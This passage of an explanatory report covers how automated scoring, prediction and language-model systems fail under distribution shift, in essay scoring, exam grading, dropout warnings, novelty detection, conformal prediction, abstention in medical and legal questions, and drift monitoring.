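A kappa of 0.55 is still below 0.70, a common minimum for essay scorers. Bexte and colleagues kept the training short to save energy, so longer training would probably improve the result. But their new tasks came from the same collections as the old ones, with similar pupils and kinds of question. Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed (2026), in *Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?*, tested eight scorers designed for new tasks on three datasets and found that performance varied considerably between datasets. A school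 therefore can't assume that a published kappa for new tasks will hold for its own tasks.

Whether a new task causes concept shift depends on what the scorer receives. If it receives only the essay, the right mark for the same text can change from one task to the next. For example, a good essay about Mars is off topic when the question is about phones. A scorer that also receives the question and the marking guide at least has the information it needs.

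### Language models as markers

Language models can use the question and the marking guide without further training. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, on more than 5,000 essays in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. On two school tasks, the kappa between two human markers was 0.72, but the kappa with the human marks was below 0.30 for every model. On university essays by learners of English, the highest kappa for any model was 0.34.

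These low figures partly reflect how the models used the marking scale. On one of the school tasks, Llama 3's marks correlated at 0.57 with the human marks, so it ranked the essays moderately well. Adjusting its marks to match the average and spread of the human marks would raise kappa to about 0.57, although this requires some human-marked essays. Showing the models two marked examples sometimes helped a little.

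The models gave higher marks than people did to short, underdeveloped essays that addressed the question, and lower marks to long, well-developed essays with minor spelling or grammar errors. As a result, they tended to score very weak essays too high and very good ones too low.

Any second marker would produce part of this pattern, since an essay with the lowest possible human mark can only get the same mark or a higher one from someone else. But on one of the school tasks, most of the models' marks were also bunched in the middle of the scale, which suggests that the models avoid extreme marks. That would be a problem for a pupil whose unusual essay deserves a 6 or a 2.

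The study included none of the leading models of late 2026. Newer models in the study did not consistently agree with people more than older models did, so a stronger model may not mark more like a teacher unless its developers work on that specifically.

### Texas retrains its scorer for each exam

Texas largely avoids the problem of new tasks by retraining its scorer on answers from the exam itself. The state began using a scoring engine for most written answers in its yearly school tests, called STAAR, in December 2023. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to mark at least 25% of the answers. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how this worked for the reading and writing tests:

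1. Before the exam, the contractor Cambium trains the engine on human-marked answers from an earlier trial of each task.
2. During the exam, the engine marks every answer. People also mark a random tenth of the answers without seeing the engine's marks.
3. Cambium retrains the engine on part of this random sample, and the new version marks every answer again.
4. People mark the answers that either version flags as unusual or low in confidence. Whenever a person has marked an answer, the human mark is final.

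The final version used between 2,515 and 8,144 answers per essay task for training and testing. Its training essays therefore came from the same task and the same year's pupils as the essays it marked. People marked 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers, a total that includes short answers as well as essays.

To estimate confidence, Cambium trains a second model to predict whether the engine's mark will match the human mark, and sends the tenth of essays with the lowest confidence to people. The table compares the engine with human markers on the random sample and on the low-confidence essays. Essays get up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for language conventions, such as grammar and spelling. Each range in the table covers eight tasks.

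| Essays | Part of the mark | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Ideas | 49–59% | 0.86–0.92 |
| Random sample | Conventions | 54–61% | 0.81–0.88 |
| Low confidence | Ideas | 33–50% | 0.51–0.76 |
| Low confidence | Conventions | 27–44% | 0.38–0.67 |

The confidence estimate identifies essays that the engine marks badly, but people also find these essays hard to mark. The average kappa between two human markers was 0.27 lower on them than on the random sample, so the human mark that replaces the engine's is also less certain. On the random sample, the engine's two component models agreed with individual human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other.

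These figures provide little evidence about unusual essays, because the agency left out every essay that the engine or a human marker had flagged as unusual or invalid. Separate results for the flagged essays show that some flags were much more useful than others. One flag picks out essays with many words not found in the training essays. Experts gave 97% to 100% of these essays no points for ideas, so the flag mostly found worthless answers. The agency is considering whether people still need to read them.

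Another flag marks essays with odd scores, such as those on which the two component models disagree by more than a point. In the tenth-grade task, experts gave 38% of these essays no points for conventions and 22% full marks, so human review was clearly worthwhile.

The satirical dialogue would pass the vocabulary check if it used ordinary words. A person would mark it only if it triggered another flag or was in the random sample. Cambium also tried to train a detector for answers that human markers reject, such as those that are off topic or not in prose, but it often had too few examples. It had removed these answers from the engine's training data, so if a pupil responds with a poem, that data may contain nothing similar.

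About 10% of essays received an automatic zero that no person checked. Most of these essays had fewer than nine words or consisted mainly of text copied from the question or reading passage. A zero is probably right for nearly all of them, but the rule allows no exception for a pupil who had a good reason to quote at length.

### The Dallas rescoring

Several Texas school districts doubted the machine's marks, partly because so many essays had received a zero. When a district disputes a mark, a person marks the answer again, and the mark cannot go down. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that the Dallas district submitted more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43% gained points. In 2025, 35% of the 5,420 tests it submitted gained points. At one high school, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it.

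These percentages are weaker evidence against the engine than they seem. In the state's study, the engine's mark for each part of an essay differed from the human mark about 40% to 50% of the time. If the human mark was higher in half of these cases, having a person re-mark randomly chosen essays would raise the mark on each part for 20% to 25% of them. Districts also submit essays whose marks they expect to rise, because they pay $50 when a mark doesn't change. Ordinary disagreement between markers could therefore explain an increase for about a third of the submitted tests. The state also notes that people, not the engine, originally marked some of the disputed answers.

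The third-grade results are harder to explain. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests; 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained at least 4 points out of 10. In the 2024 study, the engine and the human markers differed by more than a point on only about 7% of third-grade essays for each part of the score. Careful selection by the district could explain some of the gap, but about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted across the whole state also gained points. This looks more like a problem with a particular task than normal variation, although the newspaper reports no confirmed cause.

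Some districts had sued the state in 2024, partly over the computer scoring, and lost in July 2025. The chief justice wrote that marking an essay a second time shows whether a person and the machine agree, but not which of them is right. That is true of a single essay, but many differences in the same direction would be evidence of a fault if a random sample showed them too. Disputed essays alone wouldn't be enough, because their marks can only go up or stay the same.

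### An error that a teacher found

The Massachusetts state tests (MCAS) had a clearer failure in 2025. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that the scoring system wrongly marked about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, spread over 145 districts. A teacher at a primary school in Lowell noticed in July that some pupils' marks didn't fit their essays. An assistant superintendent re-marked three of the essays. Two were off by one or two points, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7.

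State officials blamed a temporary technical issue, which the testing contractor fixed by early August. Nothing suggests that the essays were unusual, so the incident does not prove distribution shift, but it does show that checking failed. People mark 10% of the essays a second time to look for discrepancies. If those essays were chosen at random, they should have included about 140 of the wrongly marked ones.

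The 140 essays are only 0.2% of the 75,000 in the sample, and human markers disagree with a machine far more often than that, so an average would easily hide them. A search for very large differences, such as 0 against 6, would have had a better chance of finding them. The error came to light because the state lets districts question preliminary results before it publishes the final ones.

### Why did the pupil get it wrong?

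Teachers need more than a mark to decide what to do next, because a pupil who made a careless slip needs a different response from one who misunderstands multiplication. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested whether language models could distinguish these causes of error in transcripts of online mathematics lessons.

Two researchers labelled each of 100 mistakes with one of five causes, such as a conceptual gap or a procedural slip, or with "not applicable" if the transcript contained too little evidence. They settled disagreements by discussion. Three models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5) then labelled the same mistakes with the same instructions and 17 worked examples. Agreement was measured with unweighted kappa, which counts every mismatch equally, because the causes have no order.

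Each model's agreement with the human labels was between 0.52 and 0.60, but the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78. They shared a tendency to diagnose conceptual gaps, which was their most common wrong answer whatever the true cause. A teacher who trusted this diagnosis might reteach a topic the pupil already understood, and one tutor told the researchers that pupils could start to believe they were bad at mathematics.

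The models also diagnosed mistakes when there was too little evidence. People chose "not applicable" for 21% of the cases, while the models chose it for 9% to 10%. In one case, the recording became unclear after a pupil had correctly stated two steps of a division but before any final answer, yet all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. BUGGY, by contrast, gave no diagnosis when none of its catalogued errors reproduced a pupil's answers.

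The study is small and deliberately includes many cases that are hard to classify. The two people labeling them at first disagreed on 29 of the 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.59, so the task is difficult for anyone who has only a transcript. Still, the result is evidence against using several models to check one another, because a majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.57 with the human labels, lower than that of the best single model. Using a newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning didn't help either.

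### The best pupil at a weak school

Past results can also mislead a system that predicts what a pupil would have achieved. In 2020, England cancelled its school exams because of COVID-19, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide most university places. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, the algorithm predicted how many pupils at the school should get each grade, then assigned the grades in rank order without using the teachers' estimates.

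For a school where every pupil's earlier exam results were available, the predicted share of pupils with a given grade was:

P = C + (q − p)

C is the share of pupils at the school who got that grade in recent years. q is the share predicted from this year's pupils' earlier exam results, using national data, and p is the same prediction for the recent groups. If this year's pupils had stronger earlier results than the recent groups did, the school's predicted grades went up.

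Suppose 20 pupils take mathematics at a school where nobody has recently got an A*, the top grade, so C is 0. One of this year's pupils is exceptional, and her earlier results raise q to 5%, compared with 3% for p. The predicted number of A*s is then 2% of 20, or 0.4. She would normally get an A at best, even if her teacher ranked her first and was certain of an A*.

The algorithm could be nearly right about the school as a whole and still be wrong about her. It had little evidence about pupils like her at that school, and it gave no weight to her teacher's judgement of her work, which was the best evidence available. It did use teachers' estimates for very small groups, which particularly helped private schools because they tend to have smaller classes.

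The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had estimated. Many of those estimates were generous, so some had to be lowered to keep grades comparable with other years. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm within days of publishing the results, and pupils received their teachers' grades unless the algorithm had given them a higher one.

### Dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System also used earlier pupils' outcomes to score pupils in grades 6 to 9 from 0 to 100. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, a score of 60 meant that 60% of very similar pupils in earlier years had graduated from high school on time. The score was therefore reliable only if later cohorts behaved like earlier ones.

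Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated Wisconsin's dropout prediction system with nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data about whole schools or districts would predict dropout just as reliably as data about individual pupils, because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that even accurate individual predictions may add little where inequality largely determines the outcome.

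Relying on a school's record does much less harm here than it did in England. If a state gives extra support to every pupil at a struggling school, an exceptional pupil gets help she may not need, but she doesn't lose a university place.

When the Wisconsin system predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, according to The Markup. As with the sepsis alerts, most warnings can be wrong simply because the outcome is rare, even if flagged pupils are at much higher risk than average. The error rate therefore doesn't prove that the cohorts had changed.

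Some of the warnings may also have looked wrong because they prompted help that worked, as can happen with hospital alerts. Nobody can tell how often this happened. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. The state withdrew the scores in October 2023 to explore other tools.

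### Testing on the next cohort

A developer who wants to know how a dropout model will perform next year has to test it on students who entered after those in the training data, but many tests don't do this. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, studied 33,133 students who entered the University of California, Irvine, between 2011 and 2016. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.83 with data from a student's first year and 0.91 with data from the first two years. They tested it by cross-validation within these six cohorts, so the figures don't show how it would perform for students who entered after 2016.

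The higher figure also needs careful reading, because some of the students the model flagged had probably stopped attending already. The study counts students as dropouts if they never graduate and miss at least four terms in a row, and after two years the most useful predictor by far was the number of terms in which a student had enrolled. The first Epic sepsis model similarly did best on patients whom doctors were already treating. Academic advisers need the dropout warning earlier, when the prediction is less accurate.

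*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes several ways that information about the future gets into such tests. For example, a developer may calculate a student's longest break from study over the whole record, including terms after the date of the prediction. Mixing cohorts that studied under different rules can also inflate the score. If one cohort had a stricter attendance policy and more dropouts, a model can learn to recognise that cohort, which does not help it make predictions about students who enter under a new policy.

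Holding out a whole cohort is better than splitting students at random, but the model may still be trained on data from later students. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) holds out each of 15 entry cohorts of engineering students in turn and trains on the others. It describes this design as a realistic imitation of predicting dropout in a new cohort. But for every cohort except the newest, the training data includes students who entered later, whose records no university would have had at the time. Only the test on the newest cohort matches real use, and a single cohort can't show whether a model will still work after the next policy change.

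## Can a system recognise a case it should not decide?

Even a perfect test on the next cohort would measure how often a model is wrong without identifying which students it is wrong about. A more useful system would decide the cases it can handle and abstain on the rest, passing them to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of abstention to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case. For example, if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a referral, the system should refer every case in which its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

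The hard part is estimating that chance for a novel case, because the system has learned from few similar cases or none. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such cases one at a time. (Noticing that a whole stream of cases has changed is easier, since evidence builds up over many of them.)

### Three scores for unfamiliarity

Most detectors compute a single score for each case and flag the case if the score crosses a cut-off. The three best-known scores use quantities that a trained classifier already computes.

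Suppose a tool chooses between flu, COVID-19 and a cold. For each disease c, it calculates a raw score f_c, and then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

The simplest detector flags the patient if the highest of these probabilities is low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such probabilities only compare the known classes with one another, so they need not show whether the case belongs to any of them. For example, a typical flu patient with raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 gets a 98.7% probability of flu. A patient with a new virus might get raw scores of 5, 0 and 0 and the same probability of flu, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores.

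The energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which the probabilities discard:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c)

The energy is −10.01 for the flu patient and −5.01 for the patient with the new virus. Higher energy suggests a less familiar case, so a cut-off of −7 would flag only the second patient. But if the new virus caused typical flu symptoms, the raw scores could be 10, 5 and 5 again, and this detector would miss the patient too.

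The third score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the network's internal features, a list of numbers z that the network computes just before the raw scores. Developers record the average list μ_c for each class in the training data, and a matrix S that describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is:

D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

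If the features vary independently, each one adds the square of its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is five units from its average adds 25 if its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if its standard deviation is 10. A novel case can therefore go undetected if none of the network's features respond to what is unusual about it, or if the unusual part affects only features that vary a lot among ordinary cases.

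### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment can make such detectors reliable, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate the classes it knows. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features it computed for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

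Scores based on class probabilities also reflect doubt about which known answer is right, which is different from unfamiliarity. A patient who could have either flu or a cold is a doubtful case but an ordinary one. Li and colleagues found errors in both directions. Familiar photographs that contained several known objects produced low confidence, and the scores barely separated them from unfamiliar images (AUROC of about 0.6). Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no known class, produced as much confidence as familiar images did. With the cut-off set so that 95% of familiar images passed without a flag, the probability-based scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average across 14 image models.

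The usual remedies helped only partly:

- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train a classifier to be unsure about a collection of odd images. This improved detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.
- **An extra answer.** One network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then handled bottles and cans correctly, but not hamsters or mice.
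- **Several networks.** Disagreement between networks can reveal that the data don't settle an answer. It shrinks as the training data grows, though, and novel cases don't stop arriving.
- **Larger models.** Even a very large model pretrained on images from across the internet left an error of over 5% that no detector using its features could remove.

A system could also estimate p(x) directly, the share of training cases that look like x. Li and colleagues object that p(x) alone doesn't show whether a case came from the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, that depends on p(x|other)/p(x), where "other" is the unknown distribution, and nobody knows p(x|other) in advance. The objection is weaker if novelty means that the training data contained almost nothing similar, since p(x) is then the right quantity to estimate. But in their experiments, models that estimated p(x) better were not reliably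 better at detecting novel cases.

A hospital might only need to know which answers are likely to be wrong, whatever distribution the patient came from. For that purpose, doubt between flu and a cold is a good reason to call a doctor. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that scores used to detect unfamiliar cases can also predict a classifier's ordinary mistakes. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on predictions of material properties and found that, on average, they were close to guessing at recognising unfamiliar materials. Yet for every detector, declining the highest-scored cases reduced the prediction error in most settings. On a scale where 0 is declining at random and 1 is always declining the worst errors first, the weakest detector averaged 0.14.

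Although that gain is modest and comes from materials rather than patients, the reply is right about what a detector is for. But it doesn't help with the dogs or with a new virus that looks like flu, because in those cases the system is confident and wrong. The scores therefore fail by the hospital's standard as well.

A flag also doesn't show what is unusual about a case. Jaziri and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, different shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of any single score. A radiologist therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a scan is blurred or the patient has a disease the system doesn't cover.

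Published results can understate or overstate how well a detector works. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the supposedly unfamiliar images in one widely used benchmark included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Other results are too high because developers often tune a detector on images from the same unfamiliar dataset they later use to score it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows that such a detector can learn to recognise that dataset rather than novelty in general.

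Rankings of detectors don't carry over well between models either. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), replacing only the underlying model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings. A hospital would therefore have to test a detector with its own system, on kinds of unusual cases that weren't used to tune it.

### The invisible gorilla

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of factory products, and found that the strangest inputs were often not the easiest to flag. With the skin lesion classifier, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although red ink looks more like a lesion. The overlooked ink also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by about 9 percentage points on photographs with black ink and by 20 on those with purple ink.

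This is called the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

The X-ray experiment gives the clearest evidence that the effect depends on which features the classifier has learned to use. The classifier had to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area. When the researchers added small squares to the images, the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in all the training images and trained new classifiers, the dark squares became easier to detect.

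On skin photographs, detectors based on internal features lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the ink or colour chart did not resemble a lesion. Detectors based on the classifier's output lost only 1.5 points, but many of them were poor at detecting colour charts of any colour. Across all 40 methods, the better detectors tended to lose more.

The gap may arise because colour mostly affected features that already varied a lot among ordinary photographs, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such features little weight. Anthony and colleagues used photographs with colour charts to find the features most sensitive to colour, then removed those features. This also narrowed the gap for ink, at least for several of the feature-based detectors. A hospital could use the same method only for a kind of oddity it already had examples of.

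### How many alarms are right?

Even a much better detector than these would raise mostly false alarms, because novel cases are rare. If 1% of cases were novel, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of familiar cases, about 85% of its alarms would be false.

| Per 10,000 cases | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
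| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of familiar cases. At the same 5% rate of false alarms, the detectors in Li and colleagues' tests caught less than 40% of unfamiliar images, which would make at most about 7% of the alarms correct here. As with the sepsis alerts, a detector with a high AUROC could still produce mostly false alarms.

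Flagging may still be worthwhile even if only 15% of flagged cases are novel. Reviewers would find 90% of the novel cases by checking 6% of all cases, and a flagged case is 15 times as likely to be novel as one picked at random. Some of the 495 false alarms will also be familiar cases that the system gets wrong. How much a review achieves depends on what triggers it, as the Texas essay flags showed, and on whether the reviewer has time for six false alarms per novel case.

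### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers for each case, rather than labelling the case as familiar or strange. These sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, and they are larger when the system is less sure. The method works with any classifier and needs only calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

Suppose the tool for flu, COVID-19 and colds should include the right diagnosis for at least 80% of patients, and the clinic has nine calibration patients.

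1. For each calibration patient, look up the probability that the tool gave to the correct diagnosis. Here the nine probabilities are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 35% and 10%.
2. Subtract each from 1 to get an error score: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the required rate by the number of calibration patients plus one, rounding up if necessary. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-smallest score, 0.65.
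4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose error score would be no more than 0.65, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 35%.

| New patient | Flu | COVID-19 | Cold | Diagnoses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Flu |
| B | 48% | 40% | 12% | Flu, COVID-19 |
| C | 34% | 33% | 33% | None |

The clinic could accept the tool's answer for patient A and ask a doctor to see the other two.

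In general, for a chosen error rate α, the set C(x) satisfies

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the nine others, the new patient's error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 10th among the ten. In eight of these ten positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the correct diagnosis is in the set. This proof doesn't require the tool's probabilities to be accurate, but a bad tool produces larger sets.

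The guarantee holds on average over all patients, so the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 85% of flu patients and for almost none of those with a rarer disease. It also doesn't mean that 80% of the single-diagnosis sets are right, though a busy doctor might read it that way.

Above all, the guarantee requires the new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose a new virus appears that isn't among the tool's possible diagnoses. For patients with the virus, the set will never contain the correct diagnosis, however large it is. If they make up 1% of patients and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls only from 80% to about 79%, which would be easy to miss. If they make up 30%, it falls to 56%.

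In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on medical exam questions, using conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. They also removed key details from the questions and added an option to abstain. Larger sets went with lower accuracy and more abstention, so set size is a useful warning sign. But removing key details enlarged the sets much less than adding the option to abstain did. Part of that difference may arise because an extra option gives the model one more answer to assign probability to. Still, a model should become much less sure when it loses the facts it needs, and these models mostly didn't. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

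### A 5% certificate under a changed mix

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, show what can happen to such a guarantee when the mix of cases changes. They studied when a compressed clinical model could stand in for the full one. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, which lets a hospital keep patient data on its own machines. They had each of 11 models accept or reject facts that software had extracted from patient summaries. The compressed model's decision stood if its raw scores for "accept" and "reject" were far enough apart; otherwise, the full model decided.

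They set the required gap with a method related to conformal prediction, using 1,250 calibration decisions, so that the compressed model would disagree with the full one on at most 5% of the decisions it was allowed to make. The 5% limit held on new patients with the same mix of decisions. Then they kept the gap fixed and varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50%. The worst model's disagreement rate was above 5% at every mix and reached 9.5%.

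OpenBioLLM-70B, which reached 9.5%, shows why. Its compressed version disagreed with the full one on 17.4% of its rejections, but rejections were only about 7% of its decisions, so these disagreements hardly affected the average. When half of the decisions were rejections, they made up most of it.

To fix this, Lazem and Teahan set separate gaps for acceptances and rejections. The worst disagreement rate then stayed between 2.7% and 3.9% at every mix. For OpenBioLLM-70B, this protection came entirely from abstaining, as the method sent every rejection to the full model. The calibration data held only 91 of its rejections, so even if the two versions had agreed on all of them, the method could not have guaranteed a disagreement rate below 7.3%. Across the 11 models, the class-by-class method referred between 1% and 20% of decisions.

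The test changed only the proportions of the two decisions, not the mix of cases within each class. A new kind of patient would change that mix, and then even the class-by-class guarantee would no longer hold. The certificate also covers only agreement with the full model, so if the full model wrongly accepts a diagnosis, a compressed model that makes the same mistake counts as a success.

### How sure is a language model?

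A language model that answers in free text has no short list of classes to score, and its developer may not disclose the probabilities it assigns to words. The simplest alternative is to prompt the model to state its confidence. But a stated confidence of 90% is also generated text, and it need not match how often the model is right. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that models often express wrong answers with great confidence.

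Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The wording will vary even when the meaning doesn't, so researchers group the answers by meaning first. A second model checks each pair, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. With p_k as the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, is:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

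Suppose a lawyer's software produces ten answers to the question of whether a German tenant may object by email to an eviction. If seven answers mean no, two mean yes and one means that it depends, the entropy H is 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. The software could withhold any answer with an entropy above some cut-off.

This catches guesses, since a model that makes up an answer tends to make up a different one each time, but it doesn't catch errors the model has learned. A model trained before the law on objections changed could answer "no" all ten times, with an entropy of 0, and still be wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) looked only at questions on which every sampled answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the same meaning. On two sets of questions, about 25% and 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

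Phillips and colleagues measured the consequences for medical use with four small models. On general trivia, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88. But on biomedical questions, one model could reach a 15% error rate with an entropy-based cut-off only by declining nearly every question. When the researchers chose a cut-off to meet a strict error target, the actual error rate was well above the target.

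Combining entropy with a simple classifier gave better results. The classifier uses the model's internal features to predict whether its answer will be right, and it rated many answers with zero entropy, where every repeated sample agreed, as risky. It helped least on the hardest medical questions, and training it requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Larger models may make fewer unanimous errors, but repeated sampling can't detect those that remain.

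### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. A low error rate alone does not show that this worked, because a model that declines every question makes no mistakes. *I-CALM* (2026) describes the failure as indiscriminate abstention, which withholds correct answers along with wrong ones. Researchers therefore report both coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

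Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 18 wrong, a risk of 20%, while another answers 50 and gets 5 wrong, a risk of 10%. The first might do just as well as the second if it withheld its 40 least confident answers, so its higher risk doesn't show that it is less safe. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore argues that a fair test compares risk at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), which the usual measures for trained abstention don't do.

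Developers can also train a separate selector to decide whether to show the model's answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. The selector showed more answers than a calibrated cut-off on the model's confidence did, and a smaller share of them were wrong.

### When the right precedent is missing

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in law. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

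Each question shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided (its holding) removed. The model must pick the missing holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

He tested ordinary language models and decision models, a type first released in September 2026. Decision models are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows the two kinds of error for six of the ten models.

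| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when the right one was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev was the most cautious, but it declined about 955 questions that had a right answer among the options. Judging by its accuracy on the original test, where it couldn't decline, it would have got roughly 620 of those right. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined about 150 such questions and would have got about 90 of them right.

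Jev's caution didn't lead to noticeably fewer wrong citations overall. Across questions that listed the right holding and questions that didn't, Jev chose a wrong holding in 18.1% of cases and Gemini in 18.7%. When the right holding was listed and Jev answered, it made more mistakes than Gemini. Jev's main advantage is its price, which is about a twentieth of Gemini's.

A law firm can use a decision model's probabilities to set its own cut-off for when to check a citation, which it cannot do with a language model that returns only its choice. Demir suggests that the cut-off should depend on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, which will differ between a first draft and an appeal brief.

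The same study includes a small test of trained abstention. Before training, Qwen3-8B declined 58% of the questions that had a right answer and chose a wrong holding in 22% of those that had none. After training on 10,000 examples with correct answers, it declined only 7% of the answerable questions but chose a wrong holding in 38% of the unanswerable ones. Training still made it much better at telling the two groups apart, raising the AUROC of its probability for "none" from 0.66 to 0.89. A stricter cut-off could use some of this improvement to reduce wrong citations.

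The best result came from having the software accept Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider had chosen the same one. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions but raised unnecessary referrals to a person from 3.0% to 12.7%. Most lawyers would accept that trade of about one extra check for each wrong citation avoided. Agreement between models doesn't always help this much. The models that diagnosed pupils' mistakes in mathematics shared a bias, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

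Demir tested cheaper models, at the lowest reasoning setting where there was one, so the flagship models of late 2026 may do better. Demir also tested only one way for a holding to be missing. In practice, a court may have overruled the case, or the case may come from the wrong jurisdiction, and a model that notices a mismatched holding could still miss either problem.

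## How can an institution detect a decline and repair it?

Drift monitoring compares a system's recent inputs, outputs or results with those from an earlier period when the system worked well. Because it compares groups of patients, it may reveal a change after a few hundred novel patients, even with a detector that misses most of them individually.

A hospital has the inputs and outputs as soon as the system scores a patient, but outcomes take longer. The wait is at least two weeks for a tool that predicts death within two weeks, 90 days for the veterans' risk score, and about six years for a dropout score for a pupil in grade 6. A law firm may never find out whether an answer was right if the dispute settles. Outcomes are the only direct evidence of accuracy, but because they come late, sensible monitoring also uses inputs and outputs, which are available early but hard to interpret.

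### Control charts on results

A control chart plots one number over time, with limits that show how far chance alone would normally move it. Engineers developed these charts in the 1920s to watch factory output. Take the sepsis alert described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, on wards where 10% of patients develop sepsis. If 1,000 patients arrive each month, it produces about 170 alerts, 47% of them correct. Even if nothing changes, that percentage will vary from month to month with a standard deviation of

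√(0.47 × 0.53 / 170) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

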